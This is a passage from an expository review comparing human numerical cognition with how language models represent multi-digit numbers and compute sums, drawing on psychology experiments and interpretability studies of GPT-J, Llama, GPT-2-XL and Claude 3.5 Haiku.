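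But accuracy alone is weak evidence for a break. With w = 0.05, the rounding formula gives 99% accuracy at four objects, 90% at six and 79% at eight, so ordinary estimation can look like exact perception followed by a decline. A better test, following Revkin and colleagues, would check whether a model is more precise at 3 objects than its errors at 30 would predict.

The number at which accuracy drops also varies far more between models than between people. In models, it ranges from a handful of dots to about 150, and for identical items in text it is usually in the tens. Training probably explains much of this variation. Pang and colleagues' model failed at exactly 50 stones because its training on images had stopped at 49. A limit that follows experience is closer to Cheyette and Piantadosi's account, in which common numbers get the most precision, than to a visual system that can pick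 out only four objects. Interference may still cause errors in crowded scenes for both models and people, but there is little evidence that it causes the change in people's accuracy at four.

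## How multi-digit numbers are represented: digits, circles and helices

People and language models usually receive numbers as digits. A system could represent 47 as one quantity, a point between 46 and 48, which psychologists call a holistic representation. It could also represent the 4 tens and 7 units separately, which is called a decomposed representation.

These codes lead to different predictions about how people compare numbers. If the code is holistic, only the overall quantities matter, so 41 should be easier than 49 to compare with 55 because it is further away. In the simplest decomposed account, people compare the tens first and look at the units only if the tens are equal. Then 41 and 49 should take equally long, because both have a 4 in the tens place and 4 is less than 5.

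### Whole quantities and separate digits in people

Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990), in *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, had 35 French adults judge whether numbers from 11 to 99 were larger or smaller than 55. Response times fell with the logarithm of the distance from 55. Even outside the fifties, where the tens digit alone settles the answer, the units digit affected response times by about as much as overall distance predicts. These results support a holistic code, in which each number is represented as a single quantity, over a process that compares the tens digits first.

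When people compared numbers with 55, they took 84 milliseconds longer on 50 than on 49, while the average difference between nearby numbers was 13 milliseconds. A number line does not explain this jump where the tens digit changes. The jump disappeared when people compared numbers with 65, but one of 170 milliseconds appeared between 69 and 70 when they compared them with 66. Dehaene and colleagues suspect that a repeated digit, as in 55 or 66, draws attention to numbers that start with it, before people convert them into quantities.

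The researchers also considered a decomposed account, in which people compare tens and units at the same time and the units affect the response if the units comparison finishes first. Under this account, people should take longer to compare 37 with 55 than 33 with 55, because 37 has a smaller tens digit than 55 but a larger units digit. The holistic account, based on overall distance, predicts the same order because 37 is closer to 55. To separate the two accounts, the researchers showed one digit 50 milliseconds before the other. If the units interfere, they should have about three times as much influence when they come first as when they come last. They changed response times by 3.7 milliseconds per unit when they came first and 2.9 when they came last, which favours the holistic account.

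*Decade breaks in the mental number line?* (Nuerk et al., 2001) reached the opposite conclusion by varying both numbers. German participants saw two numbers and chose the larger. Some pairs were compatible, such as 42 and 57, where the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit. Others were incompatible, such as 47 and 62, where 62 has the larger tens digit but 47 has the larger units digit. The numbers in each of these pairs differ by 15, yet people are slower and make more errors on incompatible pairs.

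A single number line can't account for the compatibility effect, even if the line is compressed. Compression could explain part of the difference between these two examples, because 42 and 57 are slightly further apart on a logarithmic scale (0.31, compared with 0.28). But according to *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines*, the researchers matched the two types of pair for logarithmic as well as ordinary distance. *Two-Digit Number Processing Is Decomposed and Not Analog*, by Sumalvico and Nuerk, combined 63 studies and found a large average compatibility effect (η² = 0.37), though its size varied strongly with the design and the participants.

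Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. In the 1990 experiments, people could hold the quantity 55 in mind throughout and had only one new number to convert. When both numbers are new and on the screen together, comparing them digit by digit is easier.

Many psychologists now favour a hybrid account, in which, as Sass et al. put it, people represent numbers as wholes and also on separate, interacting number lines for the digits. In its simplest form,

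RT = a − b · log D + c · I

where D is the difference between the numbers, I is 1 for an incompatible pair and 0 for a compatible one, and a, b and c are constants. A purely holistic code predicts c = 0, which the compatibility effect contradicts. A positive b is weaker evidence for a whole-number code, because pairs that differ more overall usually also differ more in their tens digits. This leaves room for the strictly decomposed account that Moeller, Huber and colleagues (2011), in *Two-digit number processing*, list as a third competitor.

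Two further results favour the hybrid account. *Congruency and distance effects vary across simultaneous and sequential two-digit integer, fraction* reports congruency and distance effects for whole numbers, fractions and decimals. In an exploratory analysis, overall distance remained a robust predictor even where people also processed the parts separately. The balance between the two effects depended on whether the numbers appeared together or one after the other.

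In *Parallel and serial processes in number-to-quantity conversion*, people pointed to where a two-digit number belonged on a number line. When the tens digit appeared late, its effect on the finger's path was delayed by the same amount. When the units digit appeared late, its effect was delayed by 35 milliseconds less than the digit itself, so people normally seem to hold the units digit briefly until the tens digit is ready. They apparently process the two digits partly separately and then combine them into one position.

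### One line and four circles

In a language model, the simplest holistic code would be a single direction along which activations move as the number grows. Last digits behave differently, because they return to 0 after 9, and a circle is a natural way to represent something that repeats. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models combine the two. They write the activation for a number a as

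h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

The first entry is a straight line. The other eight are Fourier features, a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, estimated by regression, maps these nine values to a vector with thousands of dimensions. A line and one circle make a helix, like a coiled spring. Here, four circles share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalised helix.

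We find the code for 95 by dividing it by each period and keeping the leftover fraction of a turn. Dividing by 2 gives 47.5 turns, which leaves half a turn, or (cos, sin) = (−1, 0). Dividing by 5 gives 19 full turns, so the point is back at (1, 0). Dividing by 10 leaves half a turn again. Dividing by 100 gives 0.95 of a turn, or 342°. The table compares 95 with 5 and 96.

| Part of the code | 5 | 95 | 96 |
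|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 5 | 95 | 96 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.31, 0.95) |
| Period 10 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| Period 100 | (0.95, 0.31) | (0.95, −0.31) | (0.97, −0.25) |

The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 place 5 and 95 at the same points, because the two numbers differ by 90, a multiple of all three periods. The same is true of every other number that ends in 5. These numbers differ only in their positions on the line and the period-100 circle.

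The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. On circles of radius 1, 95 and 96 are 2 units apart for period 2, 0.62 for period 10 and 0.06 for period 100. In the fitted helix, circles with longer periods are larger, which partly offsets this shrinking distance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose these periods partly from the data. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the numbers 0 to 360 and found strong repetition at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added 100 because it also had a strong signal and because people write numbers in base 10. The numbers 0 to 99 formed a nearly straight line along the direction in which the activations varied most, with a sharp break at 100. GPT-J therefore seems to represent three-digit numbers somewhat differently from smaller ones.

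To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they replaced the activation of the first number in an addition problem with a helix-based reconstruction of another number's activation. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the sum computed with the new number, at the layer where the effect was largest. For comparison, it also shows the results for reconstructions from the nine PCA directions that capture the most variation.

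| Task | Real activation | Nine PCA directions | Helix | Circles without the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 6.83 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 6.52 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.85 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix keeps most of the information the model uses. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order does not, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For division and multiplication, the helix does worse than the PCA directions, so the activations must contain something useful that the formula leaves out. The line adds little to the circles, probably because the period-100 circle already gives the approximate size of any number below 100.

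Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar helices in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B and proposed that all three models add numbers by rotating the circles like the hands of a clock.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe a more decomposed code. In their account, each digit t has its own circle,

circle(t) = [ cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10) ]

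so 395 has one point for the 3, another for the 9 and another for the 5. They trained probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When they read the numbers in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, except in base 5, where it was about 70%.

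Reading numbers from a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, gave the exact value less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart on this circle, so even a good approximate code would fail the test. The models could still represent a number's overall size, and Zhu and colleagues' probes did predict the logarithm of a number well.

The per-digit circles and the helix overlap, so finding the tens digit with a probe does not rule out the helix. For 95, the tens digit's circle gives an angle of 9 × 36° = 324°, and the helix's period-100 circle gives 95 × 3.6° = 342°. Rounding the second angle down to a multiple of 36° also gives the tens digit. However, the angle on the tens digit's circle stays the same from 90 to 99, while the angle on the period-100 circle changes with every unit. Measuring the steps from 89 to 90 and from 90 to 91 would therefore be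 more informative. On the tens digit's circle, the first step should be 36° and the second should be zero. On the period-100 circle, both should be 3.6°.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles. They gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the point for one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5. Moving the point for the 7, for example, should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A similar change along a linear magnitude direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. This is decent evidence that the circles matter, though the many failures suggest that the model also has the information in another form or had already copied it elsewhere.

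The model's errors also suggest that it represents numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the right answer is 833, for instance, models are more likely to output 633 or 823 than 834. If the model represented a number as a single imprecise quantity, its wrong answers should be close to the right one. However, mistakes in carrying also make a sum wrong by exactly 10 or 100, so these errors need not come from how the model represents numbers.

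Their comparison task avoids this problem because it involves no carrying. Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when that digit was in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. People would find the hundreds easiest, because numbers that differ in that digit are furthest apart.

Circular probes can also predict digits of answers that the model has worked out itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B and probed its activations at the equals sign. In the last layers, a circular probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer about 92% of the time, while a probe that used a single direction for all digits did poorly. But a classifier with a separate direction for each digit did as well as the circular probe. The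 digits are therefore not arranged along a line, but this comparison alone does not establish that they form a circle.

### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

A model could represent digits separately and still combine them before calculating. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) looked for MLP neurons that work on one digit position. It used three-digit problems without carries and scored each neuron by how well its activation distinguished the digit pairs in one column. For example, 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 both have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a neuron that works on the units should respond similarly to both.

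They then replaced the activations of one group of neurons with those from another problem. If the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578 and the units neurons get their activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should change to 573. The table shows how often the answer changed exactly as intended, for addition and then for subtraction.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51%, 49% | 33%, 19.5% | 68.5%, 51% |
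| Llama 3 70B | 24%, 20.5% | 15%, 7.5% | 33.5%, 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44%, 64% | 54%, 53% | 51.5%, 54.5% |

Three digits could change in many ways, so even the lower figures are far above chance. Answers with changes in other positions generally gained much less probability. The separation is not clean, though, since changing the units neurons in Llama 3 8B also raised the probability of an answer with both the units and the tens from the other problem by 11 percentage points. About 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers studied belonged to one of the three groups, so the groups are far from small, specialised circuits. When the copied units came from a problem with a carry, the tens digit usually stayed the same, which suggests that the model handles carries elsewhere.

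Tokenisation does not explain this division of labour, because Llama 3 and OLMo 2 receive and produce each of these numbers as a single token, with nothing in the input to mark out the digits. But tokenisation affects which digits a model works on at the same time. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues found that when it was about to write the first digit, it had a large hundreds group, a tens group that was large in only a few layers, and no units group. The model can leave the units for a later pass, while the tens may already matter because they can produce a carry.

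### Numbers as strings

The same digits can be a quantity or just a string of characters, as in a telephone number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1, while between 199 and 200 it is 3.

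On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Edit distance explained 16% when the prompt presented the numbers as integers and 31% when it presented them as strings, but even with strings, logarithmic distance explained 41%. The models therefore mix the two kinds of similarity, in proportions that depend on context. Marjieh and colleagues also found that this mixture can lead to wrong choices. If a task calls for an amount close to 331, a model may prefer 231, which differs in one digit, to 357, which is much closer in value.

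This string-like similarity may just result from coding each digit separately. Between numbers of the same length, edit distance mostly counts the digits that differ, and changing one digit moves the point on only one circle. But the circles also predict that 2 should be more similar to 3 than to 7, while the edit distance is the same for both pairs. Digits also influence people when they compare quantities, as the compatibility effect shows, but people's ratings might combine string and numerical similarity differently.

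### Where the circles come from

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Convergent Evolution* that a repeating pattern in a model's number vectors may not be useful to the model. They measured how strongly the initial vectors for numbers repeat at each period, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including models other than transformers and much older word vectors. Even counts of how often each number occurs in text have the same peaks.

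They then tested whether a simple linear classifier could read the remainder from a number's vector. It could for a transformer but not for an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM had stronger spikes. A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the code for a number n depends on its last digit r and the number of complete tens m:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

The strength of the repetition at period 10 depends only on A. If A = 5 and B = 0.03, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 3 lie between 15 and 18, well away from those that end in 2 or 4. If B = 31, the numbers that end in 3 lie at 15, 46, 77 and so on, mixed in with numbers that have other endings. A linear classifier can then barely beat the 10% accuracy of guessing, even though the repetition is as strong as before.

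Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, changing one aspect of the data at a time, to find out what makes the remainders readable. The table gives the classifier's score for the last digit, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible at once | 77.2 |
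| Only one number visible at once | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens visible at once | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The spikes remained after every change, even the random replacement, but readable remainders depend on which words and other numbers appear near a number. They also depend on the architecture. Giving the LSTM residual connections like a transformer's raised its score from chance to 39. The optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon, a recent optimiser, and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2, another architecture, scored higher with AdamW.

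When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, the tokeniser became decisive. If a token holds three digits and the numbers have up to nine, each token c of the answer satisfies

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the matching tokens of the two numbers. The model has to learn remainders for 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. Both optimisers then produced almost perfectly readable remainders for all three. If every number and every sum fits in a single token, nothing ever wraps around. The models then learned different codes depending on the optimiser and the random starting point, and the remainders stayed unreadable.

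The base of the number system also matters. Models that learned addition in base 15 had readable remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, while models that learned it in base 16 had none. Fu and colleagues suggest that bases 10 and 15 encourage models to represent remainders because they split into factors with no common divisor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), which lets a model break the problem into smaller ones. Sixteen can't be split this way. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three bases.

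Larger language models also learn remainders that have little to do with base 10. Llama-3-8B scored 99.8 for remainders after division by 3, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 84.4 for remainders after division by 7. A helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 therefore leaves out part of what these models represent.

It is less clear how much the readable remainders help. With further training on long additions, the transformer trained on ordinary text improved faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But the second model had also missed everything else that text conveys about numbers, so the circles may not be why the first improved faster.

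### Do people have circles?

Parity is the most obvious candidate for a circular code in people, because it is a number's remainder after division by 2. People know well which numbers are odd and which are even, and some models' wrong answers to multiplication problems still have the correct parity. But people can read parity from the last digit, and the triple-code model assigns parity judgments to the code for written digits. People can know that 4 and 8 are both even without a code that puts them at the same position, and even if they had such a code, they might not use it for addition.

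Round numbers match the spikes more closely. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes them as landmarks that occur disproportionately often in language, and notes that the base of the number system determines which numbers serve as landmarks. The spikes in models probably come partly from how people write numbers. But the experiment with randomly replaced numbers shows that how often each number appears in text is not enough on its own to produce usable remainders.

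People also process round numbers differently. When people compared numbers with 55 or 65, Dehaene and colleagues found that numbers ending in 0 took about as long as the average for their decade, although they lie at its edge. They tentatively suggest that people first represent such numbers roughly, because a round number in everyday speech often stands for an approximate amount. This finding is not evidence of a cycle through all ten digits.

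In the same experiments, the effect of the units digit increased from 1 to 9, as it would on a line. On a circle, 9 would be next to 0 and opposite 4. The increase is only weak evidence against a circle, because people were judging size and had no reason to use one.

Recordings from single neurons could provide a better test. A neuron tuned to a last digit of 4 should respond to 4, 14 and 24, but the recordings from patients covered only the numbers 0 to 9. Recordings made while patients read numerals up to 99 might reveal such neurons, although a neuron that only recognises a written 4 in the last place would respond the same way. Evidence for a circle would require graded responses that wrap around, so that a neuron that responds most to 9 also responds more to 0 than to 5.

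## How a language model adds two numbers in one pass

Researchers have traced how GPT-2-XL, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B get from their representations of two numbers, such as 36 and 59, to the sum. All four seem to work out roughly how large the answer is and, partly separately, its last digit or its remainder when divided by small numbers. Researchers give conflicting accounts of how a model finds the last digit.

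### Rough size and remainders in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) described this split in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. To get the model's provisional answer after each layer, they took the residual stream there and applied the step that normally turns the final vector into logits. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the provisional answer was rarely right but often within 10 of the correct one.

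The same conversion to logits can be applied to the output of a single layer. For 15 + 93 = 108, most MLPs raised the logits of numbers close to 108, but the MLP in layer 33 raised those of all even numbers. The logits from the attention output of layer 40 rose and fell with periods of 5 and 10. For 36 + 59, a model that works this way would raise the logits of numbers near 95, odd numbers and numbers that end in 5. The only number between 86 and 104 that meets all these conditions is 95.

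Zhou and colleagues explain why the estimate of size doesn't need to be precise. GPT-2-XL has a single token for every number up to 520, and its slowest wave has a period of 520. If such a wave has height 1 and peaks at 95, it is only 0.00007 lower at 94, so placing the peak slightly off hardly matters. A wave with period 2 drops from 1 to −1 over the same step, so it distinguishes neighbouring numbers. But the fast waves cannot distinguish 95 from 105, so the slow wave has to. It needs a large amplitude to do this because it is only 0.007 lower at 105.

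Zhou and colleagues tested which layers supply which waves by filtering waves out of the layers' outputs. GPT-2-XL did just as well without the slow waves in its attention outputs or the fast waves in its MLP outputs, so its MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum and its attention layers mainly find the remainders. In work on GPT-J and Llama, attention has a smaller role and mostly copies the two numbers to the last position, where MLPs add them.

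The fast waves depended on earlier training. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on addition, it learned only slow waves and was less accurate. It reached perfect accuracy on new sums when they gave it token vectors from a model already trained on text.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59 on its own. Single neurons in Claude respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons. Few of these features are active at any one token, and people can usually interpret them. For a given prompt, the team calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and grouped similar features by hand.

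Claude computes 36 + 59 along two main paths. One path approximates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for the pair of digits a lookup table feature, because Claude has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

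The lookup step may seem unnecessary, since Claude could have one feature that responds directly to every pair of digits whose sum ends in 5. But a feature of this kind switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. If it reads the two last digits x and y, that sum has the form

f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

and therefore

f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9)

Suppose each digit adds a fixed amount to a feature's input, and the feature turns on when that input is positive. The inputs for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 then have the same total as the inputs for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9. If the feature is on for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which end in 5, it must also be on for at least one of 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, which end in 4 and 6. A feature that is on only for 6 + 9 avoids this problem, and a later feature can combine all the pairs whose sums end in 5.

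Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths by setting groups of features in Claude to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. The final 8 is what one would expect if Claude had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. Suppressing the rough features of either number weakened the rough path but did not affect the last-digit path.

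These results are better evidence that the paths are separate than for the details of how they work. If the rough path pointed to 92, the nearest number ending in 8 would be 88, not 98. Something else must have kept the tens digit at 9, and Claude has other features that represent the sum with intermediate precision.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so its volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helps Claude predict that year in a list of references. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table where the next cost was $26,880 + $8,970, and in astronomical records where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so ended at minute 45.

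Claude can also use the result of a lookup without giving it as the answer. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to say 9. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, lead it to use the 9 in the multiplication, and it answers 27.

This reuse is evidence against a memorised answer to "36 + 59". It is less certain how much of the calculation the two paths cover. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose successful cases to publish. The replacement model reproduces Claude's activations imperfectly, and could use different steps from Claude's to do so. It also copies Claude's attention patterns rather than computing them, so it cannot show why a head attended to a particular number.

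Circuits with similar parts have also been found without a replacement model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit and whether it is odd or even. These are the model's own neurons, so they can't be an artefact of Anthropic's method, although they come from a different model than the one Anthropic studied.

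### Adding angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J finds the last digit without a lookup table, by adding angles. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | Multiple of 5 |
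| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |

The last digit needs no special rule for 6 + 9 = 15, because 540° and 180° are the same direction.

A network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it would have to multiply them, as in the clock method proposed for small networks. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at (0.81, −0.59). For their angles α and β, the cosine of the sum is

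cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1

which is the cosine of 180°. A similar identity gives the sine.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm and divide it into stages. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for 36 and 59 to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for 95, and later MLPs turn that helix into logits. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of all sums of two numbers below 100.

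The researchers tested the second stage by replacing the activation at the last position with a helix fitted to the sum. At some layers, this nine-part description preserved the answer better than 27 PCA directions did. GPT-J could complete 80% of the prompts with about 1% of its neurons active and all the others held at their average values. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and replacing the inputs with a formula made of waves with these periods kept about 75% of the performance.

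This is strong evidence that GPT-J builds a helix for the sum and uses it. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplication of coordinates that would turn the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum. Other methods, such as a lookup table for remainders, could produce the same helix. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B than of GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses additional methods. That would fit the different codes Fu and colleagues found in models trained on the same short sums.

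### Twenty-eight neurons for numbers, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer to the missing step by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it arranges the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving half a turn around it.

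Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find small sets of directions whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable effects. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the month had a success rate about 80 percentage points lower, but they could now swap the result. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

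To find out whether the result was a number or a month, researchers copied it from one task to another. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, Llama gave either the expected number or one exactly 100 too large more than 60% of the time. The copied result also differed for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. Some of Llama's mistakes about months came after the addition. When it wrongly answered questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?", the copied result was still the right number (here 30) in 63% of cases.

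Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of those in the layer, write strongly to the directions that hold the sum. Almost all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers.

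Each neuron has a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and neurons with the same period together point to a place on one circle. For 36 + 59, the group with period 20 should point to 15, and the group with period 50 should point to 45. The group with period 2 has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Without these two neurons, Llama gave more probability to numbers next to the right answer, which have the wrong parity.

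Llama's neurons also have a way to multiply, which GPT-J's do not have. Each takes two readings of the residual stream h, along directions g and u, and its activation is

SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

where SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. For questions about hours, one neuron with period 5 has a first reading that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and a second that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1. The product is large only when both are true.

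Such a neuron works much like one entry in an addition table for remainders, but its output pushes towards a place on a circle. Lookup and rotation may therefore be two descriptions of the same process. However, only about 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs this neatly, and only for months, weekdays and hours. For ordinary sums, all 28 respond to both numbers in both readings, so the example does not fully explain 36 + 59.

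Feucht and colleagues also changed Llama's answers in all four tasks by moving its activations to chosen places on the circles, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers work, acknowledges in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that this leaves the account incomplete.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama month questions with sums up to 96, and it answered 36.3% correctly. They then fine-tuned it only to make its circles for the two inputs more nearly perfect, without training it on the answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers gave 71.9%. But when they copied just the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. They recovered most of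 the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Training the circles must therefore have changed something else needed to answer the questions, possibly the conversion from numbers to months.

### How rough can the estimate be?

Claude combines a rough size with an exact last digit, which resembles the division between approximate and exact calculation in people. A human sense of magnitude could replace the rough path only if it were precise enough. If the answer ends in 5, the candidates are 85, 95, 105 and so on. To single out 95, an estimate must lie between 90 and 100, within 5 of the answer. Claude's estimate of about 92 is close enough.

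Suppose that a person has a Weber fraction w of 0.15, and that their estimates of a quantity n have a standard deviation of wn. At 95, this is about 14. The chance that the estimate picks out the right candidate is then

P = P( |Z| < 5 / (wn) ) = P( |Z| < 0.35 ) ≈ 27%

where Z is a standard normal variable. The person would choose 85 about 22% of the time and 105 equally often. If the blur comes from estimating 36 and 59 separately, the standard deviation falls to

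0.15 × √(36² + 59²) ≈ 10.4

but the chance of choosing 95 is still only 37%. To be right 95% of the time, the person would need a Weber fraction of about 0.027. With a fraction of 0.15, they could be that reliable only for sums up to about 17.

Claude's rough path appears to be much more precise than this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the feature for 6 + 9, Claude's answers spread over a range of only about 5. They tested only one sum, though, and other features may have helped keep the range narrow.

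GPT-J represents numbers along a line precisely enough for the tens of a sum but not for the units. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to its activations for the numbers 0 to 99 and got an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.997). Yet adding two numbers by their positions on the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. An R² of 0.997 over this range leaves a typical error of about 1.6 for each number and 2.2 for the sum of two, and an exact answer requires an error below 0.5. But if the errors follow a bell curve and the last digit is already known from another source, choosing the number with that last digit nearest to the line's estimate would give the right sum about 97% of the time.

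When the rough part fails, the answer should be wrong by 10, which is GPT-J's most common mistake. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, as they would be if GPT-J were forgetting to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the final step, where GPT-J raises the logits of all numbers with the right last digit and slightly favours smaller ones.

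Goodfire compares the imprecision of the larger circles to Weber's law. The parallel is loose, because under Weber's law 96 and 97 would be harder to tell apart than 16 and 17, whereas on a circle with period 100 both pairs are equally far apart.

People can get a better estimate of 36 + 59 by calculating. Rounding 59 to 60 gives 96, which is close enough to single out 95, and Claude's feature for "near 36 plus near 60" looks a little like this shortcut. Rounding both numbers gives 100, which is halfway between 95 and 105 and so can't single out either. But rounding and adding tens is calculation with symbols, so it isn't evidence that people use their approximate number system in exact sums. The training experiments by Spelke and Tsivkin aren't evidence of this either, because their students never had to combine an estimate with a last digit.

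### Explaining a sum afterwards

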